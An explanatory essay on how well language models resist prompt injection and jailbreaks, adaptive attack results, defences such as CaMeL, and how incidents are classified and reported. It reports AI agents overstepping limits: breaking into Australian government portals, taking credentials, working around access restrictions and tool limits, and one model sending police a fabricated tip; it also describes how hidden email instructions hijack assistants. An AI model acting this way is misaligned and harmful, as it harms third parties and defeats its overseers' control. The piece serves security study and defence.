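The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in tasks where the model operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The rate in those tasks was 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.0% in tasks where the model worked through tools, as the email assistant does.

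Models have sometimes become more resistant to attack as they became more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) described it as the company's most capable model so far. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card, reports that single attack attempts against the model succeeded 0.1% of the time on an older Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, was about 18%.

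OpenAI's results are also good, but its models resist direct injections better than indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. It failed about once in 10,000 direct tests and once in 35 indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in an earlier model. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so these percentages don't show whose models are more secure.

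These figures are reasonable evidence for waiting for better models, but they are limited because the Gray Swan benchmark replays attacks that people wrote against other models and allows at most 15 tries.

### What a hundred attempts can do

Write $p$ for the chance that one attempt succeeds and $n$ for the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

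$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 1-0.366 = 0.634$$

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are weaker than others. Suppose that every assistant gives way once in a hundred tries. After a hundred attempts on each, 63% of them will have failed. Now suppose instead that one assistant in a hundred gives way every time and the other 99 never do. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, but after a hundred attempts on each assistant, only 1% will have failed. In general, if $p_i$ is the rate for target $i$, there are $m$ targets, and $\bar p$ is the average rate, then

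$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

In words: when targets differ, the simple formula overstates how many of them will eventually fail.

Tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show this effect. VentureBeat reported from the model's system card that a single attempt to hijack it in a screen-based task succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after eight. Anthropic's later screen-based tests used 14 scenarios, and 78.6% matches success in 11 of 14, so all 200 attempts probably failed in the other three.

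An attacker who uses each failure to improve the next attempt can do better than the formula predicts. But a company may notice a run of strange messages and block the sender. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, whereas its simulated attackers practise on the same scenarios used in the test.

Attacks that work on one victim also tend to work on others, so an email that hijacks one assistant may hijack most others built on the same model. A 1% success rate over a thousand different emails could therefore mean that ten of them are dangerous to almost everyone, and the attacker has to find only one.

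### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but had tested them with fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated searches. The researchers instead designed attacks to beat each defence. They used derivatives to choose replacement words, trained models by trial and error to write attacks, ran automated searches that kept improving the most promising attempts, and held a competition for human attackers. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

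The study is strong evidence that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is little evidence of security. It is weaker evidence about the newest models, because most of the defences were filters, prompts or training methods that researchers had applied to older models.

Anthropic cites the study as a reason to test its models against attackers that adapt. One is Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, trial-and-error training and human advice. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then runs it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version by training Shade for longer on more varied attacks.

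The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All the models could reason before acting. Probes are an added safeguard that checks a tool's output before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
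| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because the attacker improved, while the scenarios stayed the same. When Anthropic released the model in July 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (Willison, 2026). The tests available then supported his claim, but they did not show how Opus 5 would perform against a better-trained attacker.

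Anthropic considers the stronger test very permissive because Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on. That is a fair objection to using 90.93% as an estimate of real risk, since an attacker can't practise on the email owner's actual inbox. However, an attacker can often buy the same assistant and practise on an inbox of invented mail.

The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect a different model, the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic screens requests for signs of dangerous hacking, and Opus 4.8 answers the ones its classifier flags. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, including every attack that succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded.

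This is probably the best single piece of evidence that newer models can be much more secure. But Fable 5.1 received only the requests that the classifier let through, and these may have been easier to resist than the rest. Shade had also trained against earlier models, and an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might find weaknesses that the earlier models did not have.

The fallback also shows how protection against misuse can weaken protection against hijacking. Anthropic meant it to keep dangerous hacking abilities away from users, but in the coding tests it switched innocent users' work to a model that attackers could hijack more easily. The fallback made almost no difference on the Gray Swan benchmark of old attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

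New attacks raised success rates on that benchmark too. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts and 2.8% for Fable 5. Gray Swan then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rates rose to 4.8% and 6.5%. The test conditions also changed slightly, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. In a later competition, attackers also had to hide what they had done from the user. They succeeded more than 8,000 times against 13 models in 41 scenarios.

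Competitors know they are attacking a test and face no penalty for failed attempts, so their success rates don't predict how often criminals will succeed. But their successes do show that a determined crowd can find weaknesses that a company's own testers missed.

Security companies continue to report attacks on newer models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, recorded successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates, which is a reason to doubt that its tests are typical. But even one confirmed theft of data shows that a model isn't immune.

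### Ability compared with resistance

Zou and colleagues found only a limited correlation between an agent's robustness and its size, ability or the amount of computation it used to reason. This suggests that making a model more capable does not by itself make it much harder to hijack.

Anthropic's models fit this finding. Sonnet 5 is cheaper and generally less capable than Opus 5, yet both versions of Shade succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 than against Opus 5. Some of that difference comes from the fallback, which Sonnet 5 never used, but the stronger version also succeeded against requests that Opus 5 answered itself.

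Claude Haiku 5.5 is a clearer example. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that it completed 3.3% of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. Yet it resisted adaptive attackers in coding and screen-based tasks about as well as Anthropic's leading models. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, so ability may still help in some settings, but a small model can evidently learn most of a much larger model's resistance.

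Differences between companies suggest the same. On the Gray Swan benchmark, most of the leading models from other developers failed far more often than Anthropic's, and the most resistant of those other models came from Google's faster, cheaper Flash line. This seems to reflect how much work each developer put into defending against prompt injection more than how capable its models were. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since Anthropic chose to publish it and the other models ran on public services that may have had extra protection.

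Resistance can also worsen against one kind of attack while it improves against others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, but also says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. Such instructions might be in a job applicant's letter that an office worker pastes into a chat to have it summarized. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this case is hard because pasted text arrives in the user's own message, and only its wording shows which part is the request. A tool result, by contrast, can be identified as coming from elsewhere.

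The evidence therefore partly supports the optimistic view. Newer models are often harder to hijack, sometimes by a large margin, but the improvement depends on what developers train and test for and does not automatically follow from better performance at other tasks.

### Why progress is hard to measure

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that researchers may spend another decade on attacks and defences without getting far. Their starting point is the slow progress on image classifiers. Researchers there had a precise goal, which was to stop a small change to an image from changing its label. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the image and $\delta$ the change, then

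$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{whenever } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

A common choice for $\varepsilon$ was 8 out of the 255 steps on a pixel's brightness scale. Real attackers don't have to respect such a limit, but it gave researchers a shared problem, which they still have not solved.

Rando and colleagues argue that the problems are harder to define for language models. The email assistant should do only what its owner would approve of, whatever a stranger writes. The stranger could write any text, and no useful equivalent of $\varepsilon$ limits it. What the owner would approve of depends on the person and the situation. A "harmful" answer, which a jailbreak is supposed to produce, is even harder to define.

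The problems are also harder to solve. Automated searches for attacks work less well on text than on images and often produce gibberish. Rando and colleagues say people still find better attacks on language models than programs do. This makes defences hard to test, because testing them requires strong automated attacks. Researchers can prove that a defence works for some image classifiers, but not for language models, because the attacks have no clear limit. Defenders mostly train models on known attacks or add filters.

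Evaluation is the third difficulty. A realistic test of prompt injection needs an agent with working tools, so many researchers simulate the tools and have another language model judge the results. That judge can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score because the two miss the same attacks. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

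Gray Swan's tests had a problem of this kind. Several system cards reported results for Claude 5 models "without thinking", meaning without the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Anthropic later disclosed that thinking had been turned on in these tests, because the default setting of its programming interface had changed. A specialist company made this mistake even with the developer's cooperation, so an outside researcher could easily make it too.

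Rando and colleagues' point about definitions applies less to prompt injection than to jailbreaks, because a program can check whether the assistant sent the confidential mail. They acknowledge that success is often directly measurable in such cases. Their claim that people outperform automated attackers may also be becoming outdated. The stronger version of Shade, an automated attacker, succeeded in nearly every coding scenario, although it too draws on human advice.

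Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. Some researchers think the problems look harder only because the field has moved from toy versions to real security. Rando and colleagues agree that real vulnerabilities are worth demonstrating, but they recommend studying smaller, well-defined problems as well. If researchers can't solve those, they reason, researchers are unlikely to solve the vaguer ones.

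Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image classification, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to recognise a cat in some images and not in others. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same knowledge in many ways and split a dangerous question into harmless ones. The optimistic argument also doesn't apply to the email assistant, because its owner sometimes wants it to forward mail.

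A third view is that several layers of protection may reduce the risk enough, even if none is perfect. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect users, but worry that as systems become more complicated and secret, outsiders will no longer be able to test them properly and serious weaknesses will go unnoticed.

The last opposing view is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true on average, but that worst-case resistance has barely improved. The results for Opus 5 support this distinction, since a single old attack succeeded 0.4% of the time, while the stronger Shade broke through in all 40 scenarios. "Barely" may understate the improvement in Fable 5.1, which withstood every attack that reached it in the Shade coding tests, but Shade had not trained on that model.

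### Teaching a model whose instructions count

OpenAI researchers proposed one remedy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which ranks instructions by their source. The developer's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's, then text from tools and websites. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which instructions from different levels either agreed or conflicted. The model learned to follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fitted the user's task, and to answer as if the instruction were not there if it conflicted with a higher-ranking one.

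The researchers reported a 63% improvement in resistance to attempts to extract the developer's prompt. The model also resisted some kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on, but it became more likely to refuse some harmless requests. With this kind of training, the company doesn't have to redesign its email assistant, which can still act on a legitimate request in a client's email.

Developers can mark where each message comes from with special tokens that ordinary text can't reproduce, so a stranger can't get the developer's mark by claiming to be the developer. Schneier and Barath Raghavan therefore understate the defence when they object, in a passage Willison (2025) quoted, that language models have no mechanism for giving tokens different privileges, so attackers can simply claim to have priority. But the marks are only labels, which the model can fail to follow. They also don't help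 with pasted text, because a letter copied into the user's message gets the user's priority.

Better training can make successful attacks rarer, and the recent system cards suggest that it has. But it can't guarantee that no successful attack exists. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

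The other remedy assumes that an attacker will sometimes control what the model writes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with serious consequences. The simplest version would remove the email assistant's ability to send mail as soon as it opened a stranger's message. That would stop the theft, but the user could no longer ask it to read the day's mail and send the replies.

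Anthropic uses a softer restriction called auto mode, which combines probes that check what comes into the model with a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, auto mode reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to none. However, Anthropic had collected the attacks by testing the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well auto mode would stop attacks designed to get past it. Auto mode also depends on the probes and classifier recognising attacks, and they can miss some.

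*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that doesn't depend on recognising attacks. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that can take actions and another that reads untrusted text.

Suppose the owner of the email assistant writes, "Find the total in today's quotation from the supplier and send it to my accountant." A privileged model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program:

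```
email = find_latest_email(sender="supplier")
total = reader_model("What is the total?", email)
accountant = look_up_contact("accountant")
send_email(to=accountant, text=total)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program one line at a time. When the program needs the total, the software passes the email to a second model, which has no tools. That model reads the email and returns an answer. The privileged model never sees the email.

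If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to forward all confidential mail, the reader model may be completely fooled. But it can't send anything, and the program has no step that collects confidential mail. The most it can do is return a wrong total. In the notation used earlier for the developer's instructions $s$, the user's request $u$ and the incoming message $d$, the result is

$$\text{result} = \mathrm{run}(\mathrm{plan}(s,u),\, d)$$

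The plan depends only on the developer and the user. This restores much of the protection that a parameterised query gives a database.

Separating the plan from the message isn't enough if the message supplies an address. The owner might ask the assistant to send a signed contract to whatever address is in the supplier's email, and an attacker could put a different address there. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may see it, and checks these labels against a security policy before the program sends anything. A policy might allow the contract to go to a contact the owner has saved, but require the owner's approval for an address that came from an email.

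The guarantee is that a stranger's text can't add steps to the program or send data anywhere the policy forbids. It holds even if the stranger has unlimited attempts and complete control of the reader model, as long as the software works correctly and the policy is right. The percentages in system cards can't establish such a guarantee because they cover only the attacks that testers tried.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that what the assistant reports is true. A supplier could still make the reader model give a false total or leave a competitor out of a summary. A policy also can't protect a route that its author overlooked. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image URL, so a policy that covered only outgoing mail would not have stopped it. People who see many approval requests may also begin to approve everything.

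Some useful tasks also don't fit the design easily. If the owner says, "Do what my client asks in her email," the privileged model can't plan the work without knowing what the client wants. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that outside text sometimes has to change an agent's behaviour, as when the agent reads a tool's documentation. In CaMeL, the privileged model reads descriptions of its tools, so an attacker who could alter one would get text to the model that the design is meant to shield.

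The same paper explains why policies are difficult to write for agents that work through a screen. A rule can easily refer to "send an email to a new address", but the software may register only a click at a screen position or a series of keystrokes. Fable 5.1 was also weakest on screen-based tasks in the Gray Swan benchmark. Restrictions outside the model may therefore be hardest to write for the agents that most need them.

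Debenedetti and colleagues tested their system, CaMeL, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

A loss of seven percentage points may be acceptable for an assistant that handles confidential mail. A person who uses an assistant only to summarise public newsletters has less reason to accept it. The loss may also shrink as models improve, because a more capable privileged model should write better programs. Greater ability would then make a restrictive design practical, but it would make the assistant more secure only if the company chose to use that design.

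## Failures that are both accident and attack, and who handles them

A design such as CaMeL protects an assistant against outsiders. In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website without any outsider's help while looking for a figure it needed for its task. Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, but no person intended this break-in. Jailbreaks are also hard to classify by intent, because many people who break a chatbot's rules mean no harm.

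### When a jailbreak does little damage

The standard example in jailbreak research is a chatbot tricked into explaining how to build a bomb. Critics object, as Qi and colleagues summarise it, that the explanations are naive and impractical, so the jailbreak creates no real hazard. If so, anyone who defines safety as the prevention of harm would have little reason to work on jailbreaks.

Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure regardless of the answer's value. They concede that jailbroken models posed moderate hazards when they wrote in 2024, but expect those hazards to grow.

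That reply assumes that a trick which produces a useless answer today could produce a dangerous one later, which isn't always true. Developers guard some subjects much more heavily than others. Anthropic, for example, has separate classifiers for dangerous hacking, and a jailbreak that gets a rude joke past a model's ordinary training is weak evidence of whether those classifiers would stop it. A universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any subject, is much better evidence for Qi and colleagues, because the developer would have a serious problem even if the sample answer were worthless.

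The critics' premise has also weakened since 2024. The best models tested on DualChem answered about two thirds of its chemistry questions correctly, so a forbidden answer is now more likely to be of some use.

### Tay and the motives of a crowd

Chatbot failures that users provoke for amusement are harder to classify. Qi and colleagues place Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its release in March 2016, in a grey area between accident and attack.

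Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, apologised within days and blamed a "coordinated attack" by some users, but admitted that the company had overlooked the weakness they exploited. Microsoft had an obvious interest in calling its users attackers. Some of them probably were, but nobody can now establish the motive behind each message.

Motive mainly affects how long people keep trying. In the formula for the chance of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^n$, it changes the number of attempts, $n$, but not the chance that each one succeeds, $p$. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, a joker who gives up after ten has about a 10% chance of succeeding, while a thief who makes a thousand is almost certain to succeed. But a thousand jokers who each try ten times make 10,000 attempts, ten times as many as the thief. The developer of a public chatbot therefore has to prepare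 for a determined attacker even if every user is only joking.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was internally testing a model without the safety measures of its public products. The model was trying to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the model could not find the figures and broke into the Medicare statistics service. It ran commands on the server, took internal files and login credentials, and left its own files behind. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, adds that, according to the government, the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

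The model needed no account or password. OpenAI told the agency that the model got the server to run commands by submitting them through the service's public interface, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

OpenAI's models also got into two other agencies' systems that month and tried to bypass the access controls of a third. At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, a model took login details from a public crime map and used them to obtain the system's settings and logs. At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed key and used it to download survey totals. The data they downloaded from the third agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appears to have been public. OpenAI said that its models took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four agencies.

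In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and calls it "a new kind of cyber incident". The company says it wants to help develop ways to identify and disclose such behaviour by AI "whether malicious or unintentional". Leaving intent out of the reporting rule is sensible, because an agency whose credentials have leaked has to change them whether or not the leak was malicious.

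The Medicare case also exposes an ambiguity in Barnes's old formulation, that safety means the system must not harm the world and security means the world must not harm the system. OpenAI's system harmed the world, so for OpenAI this was a safety failure. Something from outside broke into the Australian agency's system, so for the agency it was a security failure. Both descriptions are correct, and neither depends on what anyone intended.

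### Anthropic's tests and the false police tip

Anthropic had a similar problem while testing its models' hacking ability. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner had built all the tests involved. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet.

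Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) classifies the incidents as both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Good evidence supports this double classification. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. The UK AI Security Institute had also reported unauthorised actions by the same model in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Better network settings alone would therefore not have fixed the behaviour.

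But the models did not behave much like hostile intruders. Anthropic found that they stuck to the exercises they were given, never tried to hide evidence, and sometimes tried to stop the task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

In October, Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four groups: Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House.

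On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" when it used an online form to send police a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model claimed to recall somebody who matched the description, though the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

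The gap in the instructions is one cause, and Anthropic could close it with one more line. But it does not fully explain the failure, because a person given the same task would not need a rule against inventing evidence for the police. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

### Three classifications and their remedies

The table applies the main definitions to these cases. "By intent" follows Lin and colleagues, "by what needs protection" follows Qi and colleagues, and "by harm" follows the broad view of safety in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 agenda.

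| Case | By intent | By what needs protection | By harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with a useless answer | Security, if the user meant to subvert the model | Security, because the guardrail broke | Of little concern |
| Tay | Depends on each user's motive | Security for the chatbot, safety for the people it offended | Safety |
| Medicare portal | Safety, unless the model counts as the attacker | Safety for OpenAI, security for the agency | Safety |
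| False police tip | Safety | Safety | Safety, with slight harm |

A minister who thinks of security as protecting the nation would rank the cases differently again. The Medicare breach would come first, because a foreign company's software had entered government systems, and the useless jailbreak would hardly matter.

Intent is least helpful in the Medicare case. If the break-in was an accident, the obvious remedy is to train the model to stop when it can't get data legitimately. Such training usually works but can fail in a new situation. A security engineer would restrict the model's network access so that it could not reach the portal even if it behaved badly. The agency would repair the server. Any one of these measures could have prevented the breach, and there is no reason to choose only one. The kind of hazard analysis Khlaaf recommends would list all three under a single entry.

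The companies' responses mix the approaches in the same way. Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a security control on a model that nobody has attacked, and it works the same way whether the model is confused, too persistent or under an outsider's control. After the October review, the company also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

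### What bug bounties accept

Companies also have to sort the failures that outsiders discover. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report flaws privately. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, OpenAI started a security bounty in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, when it added a safety bounty. OpenAI says the safety bounty accepts problems that carry a meaningful risk of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability".

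OpenAI's safety programme covers prompt injection by a third party. It therefore handles a case in which an email hijacks someone's assistant and steals confidential mail, even though the case involves an attacker, a victim and stolen data. Teams from the safety and security programmes review submissions and can transfer reports between them, so a researcher who chooses the wrong form should still get an answer.

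The attack has to work at least half the time, as Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports. There is a practical reason for such a rule. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, the number of tries $n$ that a reviewer needs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)}$$

To have at least a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed once, a team needs five tries if the attack works half the time and 299 if it works 1% of the time. A small team can't run hundreds of trials on every report, especially when many reports are mistaken.

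Attackers don't have this difficulty, because they can send the same message to thousands of assistants. The rule makes reports easier to check, but it excludes attacks that would be worthwhile for a criminal, including those that succeed 1% of the time, a rate Anthropic called a meaningful risk.

The two bounties also pay very different amounts. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety bounty opened with a maximum of $7,500, available only for high-severity, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommended fixes. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the security bounty now pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products. Exceptional findings can earn a base reward of $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, about 23 times the original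 safety maximum. Few findings qualify as exceptional, so this comparison exaggerates the difference for ordinary reports. Still, a researcher who can look for either kind of flaw has a strong reason to prefer conventional security flaws.

OpenAI's public bounty mostly excludes jailbreaks. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the rule, which gives rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine as examples of results OpenAI won't pay for. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that create a direct path to harming users and have specific, practical fixes. This puts the bounty close to the critics' position in the jailbreak dispute, since OpenAI pays for a broken rule only if harm could follow.

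Anthropic's practice has been closer to the position of Qi and colleagues. In August 2024 it began offering up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, whether or not anyone had been harmed. The programme was invitation-only and separate from the ordinary route for reporting software vulnerabilities.

Google opened a bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025. It pays for reports of attacks, including those using indirect prompt injection, that make an assistant take a harmful action in somebody's account or leak their data. Jailbreaks and objectionable answers are outside its scope, and Google asks users to report them through each product's feedback function. Google put AI security and abuse reports into one scheme with a shared reward table, whereas OpenAI set up a second programme a few months later.

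Microsoft made a similar distinction when it launched a bounty for Bing's AI features in October 2023. It excluded injected instructions whose results only the attacker would see, as well as answers that were only inaccurate or offensive. The important distinction is whether the attack affects another person, which a reviewer can check more easily than intent, for example by seeing whose mail was stolen.

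### When a flaw gets a public number

A CVE is a public reference number for a vulnerability, which lets companies, customers and researchers know they are discussing the same flaw. Many large software companies assign the numbers for their own products. The CVE programme's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Since 2024, the rules have also barred assigners from refusing a number solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses machine learning.

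EchoLeak has a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, although Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. Under an older convention it might not have received one, because administrators mainly used the numbers to decide which updates to apply. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act.

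A CVE number suits EchoLeak because the attack used a particular route through a particular product, and Microsoft could close that route. It suits the underlying weakness less well, because every language model can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. No update removes this, so the entry would never be marked as fixed. Numbering each successful wording would be no better, because an attacker could generate thousands. Jailbreaks that affect only the attacker's own conversation usually get no number either, even though Qi and colleagues would call them breaches of integrity. CVE counts are therefore a poor measure of how well models resist manipulation.

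### Two reports, followed through the rules

Suppose that the email assistant is an OpenAI product, and a researcher finds that a hidden instruction makes it forward confidential mail in seven tries out of ten. She reports this to the safety bounty. The report meets the reproducibility rule, the attacker's text comes from a third party, and the attack exposes private data. If an ordinary software fault, such as a broken filter on web addresses, lets the data out, the reviewers may transfer the report to the security programme, where the possible reward is larger. If the instruction works in only three tries out of ten, the owner of the inbox is hardly safer, but the report falls below the published threshold.

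At Google, the same report would be eligible as data theft. At Microsoft, it would not fall under the exclusion for attacks that affect only the attacker, and it could lead to a CVE if the company judged the flaw critical.

Suppose another user reports that the assistant advised them to stop taking antidepressants. Nobody attacked the model, so the report describes neither a vulnerability nor a jailbreak. OpenAI's exception for direct paths to user harm might apply, since a patient could be injured. But the exception requires a specific remedy, and "train the model to give better medical advice" probably isn't one. Google and Microsoft would treat the report as product feedback, and nobody would assign a CVE.

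The injection report would get a reviewer and possibly a reward or a public record. The medical report would most likely join a large collection of user complaints, though it might describe the greater danger to a person. A developer can use thousands of such complaints to improve a model's medical answers, which may be the better method for an error with no single cause. But the person who sent the complaint has no easy way to find out what happened to it.

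### Reports that went astray

The best-documented gaps are between organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests to a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents but missed some that also had internet access. It found a fourth case in August, unnoticed since January, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

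In the Medicare case, a warning took 84 days to reach Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare service. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August, about two months after it happened, while reviewing old training runs following an incident at the AI company Hugging Face. It told the agency nearly four weeks later, on 10 September. OpenAI says it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

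The warning was an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that somebody read it on 11 September, that Services Australia informed the national cyber agency on 15 September, and that it first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI therefore caused most of the delay, but the government added to it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded to Australian lawmakers in October that it had mishandled the incident. The Philadelphia police likewise called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

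None of these accounts describes a report that went unanswered because a company's safety and security teams each left it to the other. That is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because companies have little reason to publish such a mistake, and the person who sent the report would know only that nobody replied. The closest public example may be Preamble's private warning about prompt injection in 2022, but there was no known fix, so the outcome might have been the same whoever received it.

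### One route or several

A single reporting route would help people who can see a failure but not its cause. The Philadelphia police could not have known whether the false tip came from a prankster, a hijacked agent or a badly specified test. The owner of the email assistant might notice only that confidential mail had gone to an unfamiliar address, which could be the result of an injection or a mistake. If these people had to choose between a safety form and a security form, they would need to identify the cause before they could report the problem. Anthropic's incidents needed both safety and security specialists in any case, since one group had to correct the test environment and the other had to examine why the models continued.

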